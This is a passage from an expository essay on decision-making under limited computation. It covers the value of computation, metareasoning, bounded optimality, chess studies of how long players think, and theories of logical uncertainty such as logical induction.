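Suppose an agent must choose between A and B. A is worth 50. B is equally likely to be worth 30 or 60, and the agent could work out which. B's expected value is 45, so an agent that does no more thinking should take A and get 50. If it does the computation first, it will take A if B is worth 30 and B if B is worth 60, for an expected value of ½ × 50 + ½ × 60 = 55. The computation is therefore worth 5 before subtracting its cost. The agent should do it if it costs 2, but should take A at once if it costs 7.

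The value of computation is the expected improvement in the choice, less the cost:

VOC = E[maxᵢ EU(i | r)] − maxᵢ EU(i) − c

Here r is the result of the computation, which the agent does not know yet, and EU(i | r) is the expected utility of option i once the agent knows r. E averages over the possible results using the agent's present probabilities, and c is the cost. The piano buyer's reservation value of 80 came from the same calculation, with visits in place of computations.

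If B could be worth only 30 or 48, the agent will take A whatever the computation shows, so the computation is worth nothing. The agent can be certain that A is its best option without learning B's value. A computation can also be well worth doing even if it probably won't change the agent's choice. If B has a one in ten chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless, the computation has a one in ten chance of gaining the agent 50, so it is again worth 5.

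An optimality gap therefore limits what further thought can be worth. If the time and effort needed to finish the search are worth more to the director than the eight points between her 412 and the ceiling of 420, she should not set out to finish it, and she can know this without estimating any probabilities. A proof that only confirmed her 412 would not improve her grants, just as proving the Korean bar tour optimal did not shorten the walk. The team wanted the proof itself, as the director might if she had to satisfy a suspicious board, but an agent that cares only about the quality of its choice has no reason to seek certainty for its own sake.

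### Looking one step ahead

An agent might try to follow this advice by asking before each step of reasoning whether that step is worth its cost. This can make it stop too soon. Suppose A is still worth 50, but B is worth 35 plus two possible bonuses of 10, each decided by a separate coin flip. B's expected value is 45. The agent can work out either bonus separately.

If the agent works out whether B has one of the bonuses and finds that it does, B's expected value rises to 50, which only equals A's. If B lacks the bonus, its expected value falls to 40. Either way the agent does no better than by choosing A, so learning about one bonus is worth 0. But if the agent learns about both, there is a one in four chance that B has both and is worth 55, which is 5 more than A. Learning about both is therefore worth ¼ × 5 = 1.25.

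An agent that evaluates one computation at a time never starts, however small the cost of each. A more patient agent would first compute whether B has the first bonus and stop if it doesn't. If B has it, the second computation is worth 2.5, because it has an even chance of raising B from 50 to 55. The patient agent does one and a half computations on average, so the plan is worthwhile as long as the cost of each is less than about 0.83.

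A line of thought may look promising only to an agent with time to finish it. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) gives the example of a chess player short of time who ignores a complicated move because she couldn't think through its consequences. The thesis therefore defines one set of values for an agent that will do no more computing and another for an agent that will compute without limit. It shows that choosing computations by these values is optimal in certain cases.

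The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out, in publications from 1989 to 1991, how a program could choose its own computations. They called this metareasoning, since the program reasons about which reasoning to do. At each point the program estimates the value of every computation it could do next. It performs the one with the highest value if that value is positive, and otherwise it acts. Exact values would take far too long to find, so Russell and Wefald made some simplifying assumptions:

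- The cost of time is separate from the merits of the options. A delay takes the same amount off every option and so never changes their order.
- The program values each computation as if it would act immediately afterwards.
- Each computation changes the estimate of only one option.

The last assumption saves a lot of work because it means a computation can help only if it might change which option leads. It could do this by lowering the leader's estimated value below the runner-up's or by raising another option's above the leader's. The program can therefore ignore options that are too far behind. According to Russell and Subramanian, Russell and Wefald also had the program prepare part of this analysis in advance so that it could estimate a computation's effect quickly.

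Each assumption sometimes fails. For a couple choosing between two houses, a week's delay matters much more if another buyer is about to make an offer on one of them. The case of the two bonuses violates the second assumption. A program could avoid this problem by valuing both computations together, but twenty possible computations form more than a million combinations. Russell and Subramanian describe methods of this kind as useful approximations and see no reason to think they are optimal.

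### Choosing an algorithm instead of an option

Halpern and Pass put the cost of thinking into decision theory by changing what the agent chooses. In their model, the agent chooses an algorithm, and the algorithm chooses the option. (Formally, the algorithm is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer program.) The agent's utility depends both on the option and on the algorithm's complexity, which may mean its running time, the memory it uses or how hard it is to think of. The expected utility of an algorithm M is

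EU(M) = Σ P(s, t) · u(s, t, M(s, t), C(M, s, t))

where t is the information the algorithm starts from, s is the state of the world, M(s, t) is the option the algorithm picks and C(M, s, t) is its complexity.

Halpern and Pass's first example is a bet on whether a given number is prime. The agent wins $1,000 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, or collects $1 for saying "pass". An ideal agent would always win $1,000. Halpern and Pass expect that many people without a computer would pass on all but simple numbers.

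Suppose the agent thinks the number is as likely to be prime as not, values her time at $100 an hour, and will win $1,000 if she answers correctly or lose $1,000 if she doesn't. A full test is always right but takes 20 hours, so using it would give her a net loss of $1,000. A rough test takes one hour and is right nine times in ten. It is worth 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 1,000 − 100 = $700 on average, so she should use it. If the stakes were $50 instead, the rough test would lose her $60 on average, and she should decline to answer. For the same number, then, how much she should think depends on the stakes.

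In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) point out a difficulty that arises if the agent has already seen the number. The best algorithm then does no work and immediately prints the correct answer, either "prime" or "not prime", but the agent doesn't know which answer is correct. Likewise, the director's best algorithm immediately prints "projects 2, 5, 11 and so on".

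One solution is to have the agent choose its algorithm before it sees the number, so the algorithm has to work for many numbers. The other is to let the agent be unsure how fast and how accurate each algorithm is. This requires assigning probabilities to mathematically impossible states, such as one in which a composite number is prime. Such assignments belong to the theory of logical uncertainty.

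Halpern and Pass can then say what it is worth to be told a better algorithm. Suppose the number is below 2⁴⁰, a right answer is worth 10, a pass is worth 1, and the agent has a limited number of steps. If the number is drawn at random, the agent can simply answer "not prime". Only about one such number in 27 is prime, so a perfect algorithm would add little. If primes and non-primes are equally likely, the agent may be able to do little better than pass, and a perfect algorithm would be worth nearly 9. (This assumes that a wrong answer costs about as much as a right one gains.)

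Their second example is a safe containing a secret number between 1 and 1,000, which would be worth $1 million to the agent. The combination has 40 binary digits. After learning the first 20, the agent still has no reason to favor any of the thousand numbers, so the digits seem to be worth nothing on the ordinary way of valuing information. But they cut the number of combinations left to try from 2⁴⁰ to 2²⁰, or about a million. If the agent has time for 2²⁰ attempts, its chance of opening the safe without the digits is about one in a million, worth about 95 cents. With the digits it is sure to succeed, so they are worth almost the full $1 million.

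The director has 2⁴⁰ combinations of projects, so a reliable tip about 20 of her 40 projects would reduce her search in the same way. The safe example shows that information can be valuable because it saves work, but there the agent lacks an ordinary fact, the safe's combination. The bet on a prime is closer to the director's case because the agent isn't missing any fact about the world.

Halpern and Pass define the value of such a hint as the expected utility of the best algorithm chosen after the hint, averaged over the possible hints, minus the expected utility of the best algorithm chosen without it. There may be no best algorithm, because even an agent with three options may have infinitely many algorithms for choosing among them, and an infinite set need not have a best member. Their definition therefore uses the upper limit that the algorithms' expected utilities approach.

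A hint is also worth less to an agent that can't use it. Suppose an agent gains 100 by correctly guessing a number between 1 and 100. An informant who truthfully answers seven yes-or-no questions is worth 99, because seven questions are enough to identify the number. But an informant who reveals the number only after the agent has factored the product of two large primes may be worth nothing, since factoring is probably too much work.

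The model can also make some apparent mistakes look sensible. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that when Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those already in a plan switched to them much less often than newcomers chose them. Someone who is fairly happy with her present plan may reasonably decide that the others aren't worth studying.

People also give too much weight to the first evidence they see. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each report on it is right 80 per cent of the time. After one report, the reader has an 80 per cent chance of answering correctly. A second report doesn't improve that chance, because it either agrees with the first or contradicts it and leaves her guessing. Three reports bring the chance to 89.6 per cent, five to 94.2 and seven to 96.7. If she would give up 1.5 percentage points of this chance to avoid reading one report, and she must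 fix the number in advance, she should read five and ignore the rest.

These explanations show only that the behaviour could be rational, because nobody has measured the cost of thinking for a professor reading about health plans. A real test needs an independent measure of that cost, since almost any point at which a person stops thinking can be justified by assuming a suitable one.

### Judging programs instead of single choices

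Good's type II rationality has the same kind of problem as the algorithm that prints "prime". Of all the searches the director could have made, the best would have been to add up the winning combination first, by luck, and stop. To find that search, she would have to solve a problem at least as hard as the one she started with. Russell and Subramanian conclude that the difficulty can't be resolved by looking at one decision at a time. They propose judging the program that produces an agent's decisions by how well it does across all the situations the agent will meet.

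They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program its machine could run. In symbols, the program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that the machine M can run,

where V(l, M, E) is the average utility that results from running l on M in the environments E. The definition counts delay automatically. A chess program that always found the perfect move, but took 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so, would lose every game on time and score very badly.

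One of their examples has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 on average, respectively. If the agent knows it has 8 seconds, it should run only the third. But suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, and the agent must then give the best answer it has. In this case, a program is a list of procedures to run in order.

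| Program | Answers ready after | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 2 s | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |
| Second only | 5 s | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| Third only | 7 s | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| First, then second | 2 s, 7 s | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| First, then third | 2 s, 9 s | 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.21 |

Two of these programs reach 0.25, which no program can beat. Neither uses the procedure with the best answers, because it would too often run out of time before finishing.

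Russell and Subramanian also simulated a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. Letters arrive at irregular intervals, and the machine must sort each one before the next arrives. Slower reading programs are more accurate. When letters came every ten seconds on average, the best sequence of reading programs did about 7 per cent better than the best single program on the same hardware. The advantage grew as the arrivals became less regular, because a machine running the sequence nearly always had a quick answer it could use.

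The mail sorter's designer does the optimising before the first letter arrives, so the machine doesn't have to verify that its program is optimal. The designer needs to know how long each procedure takes, how good its answers are and how the deadlines are distributed. The designer also uses the utility function, which the machine need not represent. For agents this simple, Russell and Subramanian give methods that find the best program and prove that they work.

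For anything much richer, the designer is in the same position as the director. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. The set is finite, so at least one program in it must play the best tournament chess possible on that machine, but nobody knows which. Searching for the best program instead of the best single choice replaces a large finite search with a far larger one, although someone has to do it only once.

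Bounded optimality avoids the objection that Howard-Snyder raised with her chess novice, because by definition it requires only a program that the machine can run. But although the novice's brain may be able to run a better chess program than the one it has, she can't install it by deciding to. Telling her to "be bounded-optimal" in the middle of a game is no more useful than telling her to "make the best move". The standard is better suited to people who design machines, teach students or form their own habits.

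The standard can also approve a bad choice, which may seem odd. Suppose the best program for David, the shopper who wanted chickpeas, is to grab the nearest undamaged can, and today that can has gone bad. Defenders of rules in ethics face a similar complaint, that it is irrational to follow a good rule when breaking it would do more good. The reply is stronger here than in ethics. A program that noticed the exceptions would be a different program, and it would already have been the optimal one if the benefit of its extra checks outweighed the added thinking.

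### Whether people think longer where thinking pays

Psychologists have taken up these ideas under the name of resource-rational analysis. They work out the best way to use limited time and attention in a task, then compare this with what people do. They claim only that people act roughly as if they calculated the value of a computation, not that people actually calculate it.

Chess played against the clock is a good test because thinking uses up a player's limited time and strong computer programs can judge the moves. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied about 12.5 million games from the website Lichess. For each position, they had the chess program Stockfish pick one move after a very shallow search and another after a search to depth 15. They then used the deep search to estimate how much the second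 move improved the player's chance of winning over the first. In one position, the shallow search picks a pawn capture with the queen, but the deep search shows that this would allow a forced checkmate. In many others, both searches pick the same move, so further thought gains nothing.

Players spent longer on positions where the deep search improved the move more, under all eleven time limits in the data. As the improvement rose from 0 to 0.4, average thinking time rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. Stronger players adjusted their time to the improvement more than weaker ones did, although the difference was modest.

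A player can't know the benefit of thinking before she has done it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the benefit she could have expected, given how uncertain the leading moves looked at first. This estimate predicted thinking times better. Players thought longer in uncertain positions even when the first move that came to mind was the best. The formula for the value of computation implies the same, because that value depends on what a computation might show rather than on its actual result.

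They also measured the cost of thinking instead of assuming it, using the results of the games to work out how a player's chance of winning fell as her clock ran down. The cost rose faster than the time spent, and was higher when less time remained. A player who weighed this cost correctly would spend more time as the benefit of thinking grew, but by smaller and smaller increments, and real players did so.

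The players departed from the model in other respects. Under the model, they should have moved faster as their clocks ran down, but their slowest moves came in the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suggest that players may decide on their opening moves beforehand. The correlation between benefit and thinking time within a game was also weak, mostly between about 0.1 and 0.2. The study gives good evidence that people direct their thinking towards positions where it helps, but much weaker evidence that they spend the right amount of time there.

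In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used only chess positions with at most six pieces, to avoid relying on a chess program's judgement. Computers have solved these positions completely by working backwards from the end of the game, so it is certain which moves keep a win or a draw. A blunder is any move that turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss.

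In three-minute games between amateurs, the blunder rate rose sharply when a player had almost no time left, but it hardly depended on the time remaining when the player had more than about ten seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even when Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position.

The last result probably shows only which players stop to think, so it is weak evidence that thinking doesn't help. A player who sees the right move at once plays it, so the players who hesitate are those who haven't seen it and are more likely to go wrong. Measuring the effect of the extra seconds would require knowing what the hesitant players would have done without them.

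The difficulty of the position mattered more than either skill or time. Anderson and colleagues measured difficulty by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Players rated 1200 with 5 to 8 seconds left made fewer errors in positions where 40 per cent of the moves were blunders than players rated 1800 with 42 to 58 seconds left made in positions where 80 per cent were. The data roughly fit a simple formula in which an amateur is 15 times as likely to pick any given sound move as any given blunder, and a top player 100 times as likely. If nine moves out of ten are blunders, the formula gives error rates of about 38 per cent for amateurs and 8 per cent for top players. More time may therefore help a player little, either because the position is easy or because it is too hard to solve in the time she has.

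People may also spend time on choices that matter little. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) reports that strong players in fast games think longest when the evaluation gap between moves is about a tenth of a pawn. Picking the wrong one of two moves that close would hardly matter, so a player hesitating between them should save her time. But she doesn't know how small the gap is until she has looked, and she may also be considering a third move that would lose the game.

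Two other studies suggest that the usual calculation is incomplete. *Learning in online chess increases with more time spent thinking*, by Schut, Russek and colleagues, reports that players learn more when they think for longer, so a player who seems to think too long about one move may be improving her later ones. The cost of thinking can also depend on other people. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* (2026) is a theoretical study of games in which both players can think during a turn, but only the clock of the player to move runs down. An attack may then work only if the player to move launches it before her opponent finds the defence. In some of these games, her best move is to attack before she has established that attacking is best.

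### Learning the costs and gains from past cases

The main objection to this view is that agents rarely know how much time and effort further thought will take, or how much it will help. The Waterloo team couldn't tell beforehand how long a proof would take. Halpern and colleagues accept that in practice an agent will not know how long an algorithm will run, and Halpern and Pass admit that calculating the probabilities their model needs also takes computation. The director may know as little about what another evening of thinking would add as she does about which combination is best.

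Defenders reply that she can estimate the value of an extra evening from past cases. Suppose she has notes on twenty earlier rounds of grants, and in eight of them an extra evening raised her total by an average of five points. Her estimate for this evening is then 0.4 × 5 = 2 points, which she can work out in a minute without any theory of the knapsack problem.

Automated machine learning programs already do something similar when they choose a learning method for a set of data, because they have to train each candidate to see how well it works. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes one program that starts with the methods that did best on earlier data sets, and another that decides when to stop looking for new candidates and re-examine the most promising ones. Hüllermeier and colleagues doubt that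 such programs make provably optimal use of their time, but the programs can still save a good deal of it.

Russell and Subramanian show that estimates learned in this way can be good enough. Suppose a designer uses past episodes to learn a set of decision procedures, each within 0.02 of the best possible for its running time, and to estimate the quality of each to within 0.01. The program that looks best on those estimates will be at most 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 worse than the truly best one. The guarantee holds only with high probability, because the learning might go wrong, but more episodes make it more reliable.

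Russell and Subramanian also found a way to cope with an unknown deadline. The designer takes the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two, four, eight and so on, and has the machine run them in that order. In their simple model, a machine four times as fast that runs this sequence always has an answer at least as good as that of the program designed for the actual deadlines. A faster computer can therefore make up for not knowing the deadline. If there is no deadline but answers lose value with delay, the sequence has no rule for when to stop, so they add an aspiration level like Simon's.

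The reply works best for an agent that faces many similar problems. Russell and Subramanian's guarantee assumes that new episodes resemble the old ones, and they acknowledge that this assumption is too restrictive. Past cases can mislead when there are few of them, as with the tour of Dutch monuments, where two earlier successes made the search look finished. Someone deciding for the first time whether to emigrate has hardly any past cases to learn from.

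An agent's record also depends on how long it usually searches. If the director has always stopped after one evening, her notes contain nothing about what a second evening would have added, so she could keep stopping too early without noticing. To find out, she would sometimes have to search for longer than her estimates justify.

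## The view that an agent should assign probabilities to what it has not worked out

The agent in the earlier example can have either 0.6 for certain or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Under standard decision theory, it should compute the digit, then choose the digit if it is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the theory provides no other recommendation, although the computation is probably infeasible. Yet it seems clear that the agent should take the 0.6.

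The natural reason is that, as far as the agent can tell, the digit is as likely to be 0 as 1, so the bet is worth only 0.5. On the fourth view, this reasoning is correct, and an agent should reason the same way about any calculation it has not finished. The agent who declined to bet £100 on the digit and took £90 therefore chose rationally, because either bet was worth nothing on average. The foundation director also needs such probabilities, because when she estimates what another evening's search would add to her 412 points, she is guessing at totals that her scores already determine.

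### Savage's problem and Hacking's weaker rules

Leonard Savage, whose 1954 book set out one version of the standard model, raised the difficulty in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). Someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of π can comply with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Savage suspected that changing the theory to account for the effort of thinking would lead to paradox, but he couldn't prove it.

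Elga and Rayo (2021) give a case with higher stakes in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon, which is seconds away. Watson learns that Moriarty has left the answer on a note within easy reach. Surely he may look at it, but under the standard model he is already certain of every logical truth, including the answer, so looking would take a little effort and gain him nothing. For the same reason, no calculation is ever worth any effort to an agent who fits the standard model.

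The philosopher Ian Hacking took up Savage's problem in *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967, online edition 2012). He kept the rules of probability but made them depend on what the agent knows. She must give a logical truth probability 1 only once she knows it is a logical truth. The probability that one or the other of two claims is true must equal the sum of their probabilities only once she knows they can't both be true. The director may therefore give a probability of 0.3 to "412 is the best total", and she has to change it to 1 when she has a proof or to 0 when she finds a better combination.

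Hacking's rules allow the agent to be unsure, but they don't specify how unsure she should be. Before she finishes the search, she could give a probability of 0.3 or 0.99 and still follow them. An agent who gave a probability of 0.9 to the digit being 1 would also follow the rules, and she would bet on π instead of taking the 0.6.

### Why the rules of probability are hard to relax

An agent with coherent probabilities cannot be uncertain about mathematics, as the director's case showed. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, a coherent agent must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent who gives it a probability of 10 per cent, because there are ten possible digits, is incoherent.

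An agent who assigns probabilities to what she has not worked out also exposes herself to guaranteed losses. Suppose she thinks the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and will pay 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it is 1. A bookmaker who has computed the digit and found that it is 0 can sell her the ticket, and she loses 50p in every possible state of the world. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used guaranteed losses of this kind, known as Dutch books, to argue that a rational agent's beliefs must obey the rules of probability. But on de Finetti's version of the test, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) note in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss by knowing one logical fact that she doesn't, so only a logically omniscient agent could pass.

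That seems too severe. If the agent pays 60p for a ticket on 0 and another 60p for a ticket on 1, she can see that she is paying £1.20 for £1, so she has plainly made a mistake. When she pays 50p for the ticket on 1, she can't foresee the loss. She is no more foolish than someone who bets on a coin that the other party has secretly looked at. Followers of Hacking conclude that the argument rules out only losses the agent could have foreseen from what she knows.

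It would be too lenient to drop the rules altogether. Elga and Rayo point out that an agent who understands the word "and" shouldn't think it more likely to be sunny and windy than to be sunny. One would like to require her to respect every *obvious* implication and leave her free to be unsure about the rest. They show that a single set of probabilities can't do this. Write q(A) for the agent's probability for a sentence A. She respects the step from A to B if q(A) ≤ q(B). If she respects every step in a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, then

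q(A₁) ≤ q(A₂) ≤ … ≤ q(Aₙ),

so she also respects the implication from the first sentence to the last, however far apart they are. A proof is a chain of obvious steps to a conclusion that may not be obvious at all. The proof that the director's best combination is the best may need billions of steps, each as easy as comparing 412 with 409.

The agent could be allowed to lose a little confidence, say a thousandth, at each step of a proof. A proof of a thousand steps would then place no limit on her doubt about its conclusion. But she would also sometimes think "sunny and windy" slightly more likely than "sunny", and a bookmaker could make a small, certain and easily seen profit from her.

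### States that are impossible but not yet ruled out

The logician Jaakko Hintikka suggested in 1975 that the states an agent considers could include some that only look possible. He was writing about knowledge, but later writers assigned probabilities to such states. For the choice about π, the agent considers one state in which the digit is 0 and another in which it is 1. One of them is logically impossible, but she can't tell which, so she gives each a probability of one half and takes the 0.6.

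The director can do the same for the best total, which lies between her 412 points and the ceiling of 420. Suppose she considers three states.

| State | Her probability | Best total |
|---|---|---|
| No combination beats 412 | 0.3 | 412 |
| The best combination is slightly better | 0.5 | 415 |
| The best combination is much better | 0.2 | 418 |

She thinks her combination is 30 per cent likely to be the best. The expected best total is 0.3 × 412 + 0.5 × 415 + 0.2 × 418 = 414.7, so a complete search would gain her 2.7 points on average. An evening is worth three points to her, so even if she could finish the search tonight, she should put her combination to the vote instead, although she thinks a better one probably exists.

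This approach is simple and useful, and it supplies the impossible states that Halpern and Pass need for their agent who is unsure whether a number is prime. But it is hard to say which impossible states to admit. If any assignment of "true" and "false" to sentences counts as a state, then in some states "it is sunny and windy" is true and "it is sunny" is false. If we exclude states with obvious contradictions, the argument about chains applies again in a new form, because a long enough series of obvious steps exposes every contradiction.

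Elga and Rayo raise two more problems for this approach. Suppose someone has to press a piano key with her left hand, and could use her ring finger. That finger is both the second from the left and the fourth from the right. If her probabilities attach to sentences and needn't be coherent, the two descriptions can have different expected utilities, and the theorist has to choose between them. A similar problem arises with evidence, because a person who steps outside and sees the weather might end up with different beliefs depending on whether we record what she learned as "sunny and windy" or "windy and sunny". Elga and Rayo claim only that the approach needs to answer these questions, not that it can't.

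### An agent whose probabilities depend on the choice it faces

Elga and Rayo's own proposal builds on work by David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker and gives the agent several sets of probabilities, each of them coherent. They start with two people who need a six-letter English word ending in MT for a crossword. Both can spell "dreamt", and both would say yes if asked whether it ends in MT. One fills in the blanks at once, and the other is stuck. Both have the information, but the second can't access it to fill in the blanks.

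Elga and Rayo represent such an agent by a table. Each row lists a kind of situation in which she might have to choose and the probabilities that guide her choice there. In the stuck solver's table, the row for "working on the puzzle with 'dreamt' in mind" gives a high probability to the right spelling, and the row for "working on the puzzle without it" gives a low one. Under their rule, the agent maximises expected utility using the probabilities in the row for her present situation. An agent whose table has only one row is an ordinary coherent agent.

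The table avoids the argument about chains because the agent must respect an obvious implication only in rows where she is attending to the sentences involved. As she thinks, her attention moves from one group of sentences to another. Each time, she learns what is obvious about the sentences she is attending to, then revises the probabilities in all the rows.

For example, Moriarty has an associate offer Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence has three parts joined by "and". Simplified, they are "it is sunny", "it is not both windy and sunny" and "it is windy", so the sentence is a contradiction. Watson doesn't see this at first glance. Suppose he gives the sentence a probability of 0.2. His expected gain is then 0.2 × £100 − £5 = £15, so he should accept if he has to answer at once.

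But he can also stop and think, and Elga and Rayo treat that as one more option with an expected utility of its own. If Watson is sure that he can work out the answer, he expects an 80 per cent chance of saving himself £5, so thinking is worth up to £4 to him. He simplifies the first part, then the others, and after the last step every row of his table gives the sentence a probability of zero. He declines. The same rule can guide what he thinks about next, since he may expect more from a part he hasn't looked at than from one he has just simplified. (If he also has to calculate whether thinking is worthwhile, a regress threatens, which Elga and Rayo acknowledge.)

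On this account, the director's answer to "is this my best option?" can depend on the situation. If a colleague asks whether projects 2, 5, 11 and so on total more than 412, she can add their scores and be certain within a minute. If he asks her to name a combination that totals more than 412, the same scores don't help her. This describes her predicament well, because she has all the information that settles the answer, but not in a form she can use for this choice.

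The account is weaker as a guide to what her probabilities should be. Each row is coherent, so each row gives probability zero to every mathematical falsehood. In mathematics, a row can leave open only whether a *sentence* is true, because the sentence might have meant something else. So the agent who faces the bet on π is, strictly, unsure whether the words "the digit is 1" are true, not what the digit is. Elga and Rayo reply that a belief consists in how one is disposed to act across the whole table, so no single row has to contain it. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why the probability should be 0.2 for Watson's sentence or one half for the digit. The account describes how Watson's probabilities should change as he thinks but gives little guidance on where they should start.

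Elga and Rayo's simple version is also too demanding in places. A poker player knows that the next card has 4 chances in 52 of being an ace, 13 of being a heart and 1 of being the ace of hearts. If she has "ace" and "heart" in mind, the model requires her to give "ace or heart" a probability of exactly 16 in 52. Many sensible players would have to pause to work that out. Elga and Rayo credit the example to Sinan Dogramaci and accept that it shows a limit of what they call a toy model.

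### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues try to explain where an agent's probabilities should come from. They treat the probabilities as prices in a market. For each sentence there is a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true. If the agent's probability for the sentence on day n is 0.4, anyone may buy or sell the share that day for 40 cents. Meanwhile, a slow, reliable process proves theorems one by one. The agent's task is to get its prices right well before the proofs arrive.

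In this model, a trader is a method for choosing what to buy and sell each day, given that day's prices. It exploits the agent if its possible gains grow without limit over time while its possible losses stay within a fixed bound. Garrabrant and colleagues require that no *efficient* trader exploit the agent, and they call an agent that meets this requirement a logical inductor. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The bookmaker who knows the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is no objection to this requirement, because he can make only a limited profit from one fact. If an efficient trader keeps winning, the agent has missed a pattern it could have found.

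Some examples show how much this one requirement achieves.

- Suppose the agent keeps charging 30 cents for shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" as n increases. A trader can sell one share for each digit, a few at a time so that its losses stay limited. It collects 30 cents a share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, which leaves it 20 cents ahead on average. To stop this, the agent has to bring the price down towards 10 cents. If no efficient method can predict the digits, no trader can profit at that price.
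- Suppose a program can't print both 0 and 1, but the agent's prices for "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" add up to $1.20. A trader can sell both shares and will have to pay out at most $1. An agent that faces many such pairs therefore learns to make the prices add up to no more than $1, even while it doesn't know what the programs print.
- Suppose the price of some sentence swings between 40 and 60 cents for ever. A trader can buy at 40 and sell at 60 again and again without knowing whether the sentence is true. So every price must eventually settle down.

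The prices are coherent in the limit but needn't be at any particular time, so a logical inductor can be unsure of a theorem today. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computer can meet the requirement. Their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders together can gain almost nothing.

The director's question becomes the price of the sentence "no affordable combination of these forty projects is worth more than 412". Suppose that her foundation uses a quick routine to choose from a new list every year, and that a slow computer later finds the true optimum each time. If the routine has found the best combination in 60 per cent of years, and no quick test shows which years those are, a logical inductor's price for "the routine has found the best" will approach 60 cents. If there is a quick test, the price will come to reflect it. For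 example, when the projects with the most value for their cost use up the budget exactly, their total value equals the ceiling, so they must be the best combination. In those years the price will approach $1 long before the slow computer has finished.

This answer is more satisfying than letting the director choose 0.3 or 0.99 at will, but it is still a probability and doesn't prove that the option is best. Garrabrant and colleagues also list serious drawbacks. The algorithm wastes computing power, doesn't direct its computation toward particular questions, and has only poor guarantees of how fast its probabilities improve.

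An agent also can't simply use these prices to calculate expected utility. Oesterheld and colleagues report that this fails because the calculation depends on what *would* happen under options the agent doesn't take. If the agent never funds a project, nobody settles bets on what it would have achieved, so no trader can profit by correcting a wrong price for it. The agent might then avoid an excellent option forever because of an untested belief about it.

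### Testing every rule that promises more

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid this problem by judging the agent's choices directly. In each round, their agent picks an option from a finite set, states how much reward it expects, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given. The agent also has a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis is a rule that recommends an option in each round and estimates its reward. The list might contain every rule that a computer can run within a certain time.

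The first requirement is that the agent not overestimate its rewards. If eₜ is its estimate in round t and rₜ its reward, then the average

(1/T) Σ (eₜ − rₜ)

over the first T rounds must not stay above zero as T grows. An agent could meet this requirement and still choose badly, for instance by always taking a poor option and expecting little.

The second requirement prevents that. The agent needs good grounds to reject a rule that predicts a higher reward than the agent expects from its own choice. If a rule keeps predicting more, the agent must test it repeatedly by following it. The rule's record is the total reward from those tests minus the total it predicted for them. The agent may keep rejecting the rule only if this record falls without limit.

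To see how the two requirements work together, suppose that in every round the agent can take a guaranteed 0.6 or bet on a new remote digit of π that it can't predict. Three rules on its list have these records.

| Rule | Promise | Average reward in tests | Record after 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure option | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.45 | 0.5 | about +50 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.7 | 0.5 | about −200 |

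The rule that takes the sure option always delivers the reward it predicts, so its record never falls, and the agent can't go on expecting less than 0.6. Since the agent must not overestimate its reward, it must then average at least 0.6. Betting on digits brings only 0.5, so the agent must take the sure option in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The rule that predicts 0.7 looks better at first, but each test lowers its record by about 0.2, and the agent can safely reject it as long as it keeps testing the rule occasionally.

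If the sure option gave 0.4 instead, the rule that bets on the digit and promises 0.45 would have a rising record, and so would one that promises 0.49. The agent would have to expect at least 0.5 in the long run, and could get it only by betting. It therefore learns to value a bet on an unpredictable digit at one half, although its design doesn't include a probability for the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this in general. If the agent can quickly show that one option in each round is worth at least some amount, the agent's average reward will be at least that amount. If one option's rewards are unpredictable for anyone with the agent's computing power, the agent's average reward will be at least the average of that option's rewards.

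Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each rule has an account and can bid up to the reward it promises, but no more than its account holds. The highest bidder chooses the option for that round, pays its bid and receives the reward. Rules that promise too much lose money and soon can't bid high. Every rule also gets a small allowance each round, so even a rule that has lost its money can eventually bid high enough to be tested again. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the rules it tests, and they prove that this is unavoidable except in trivial cases.

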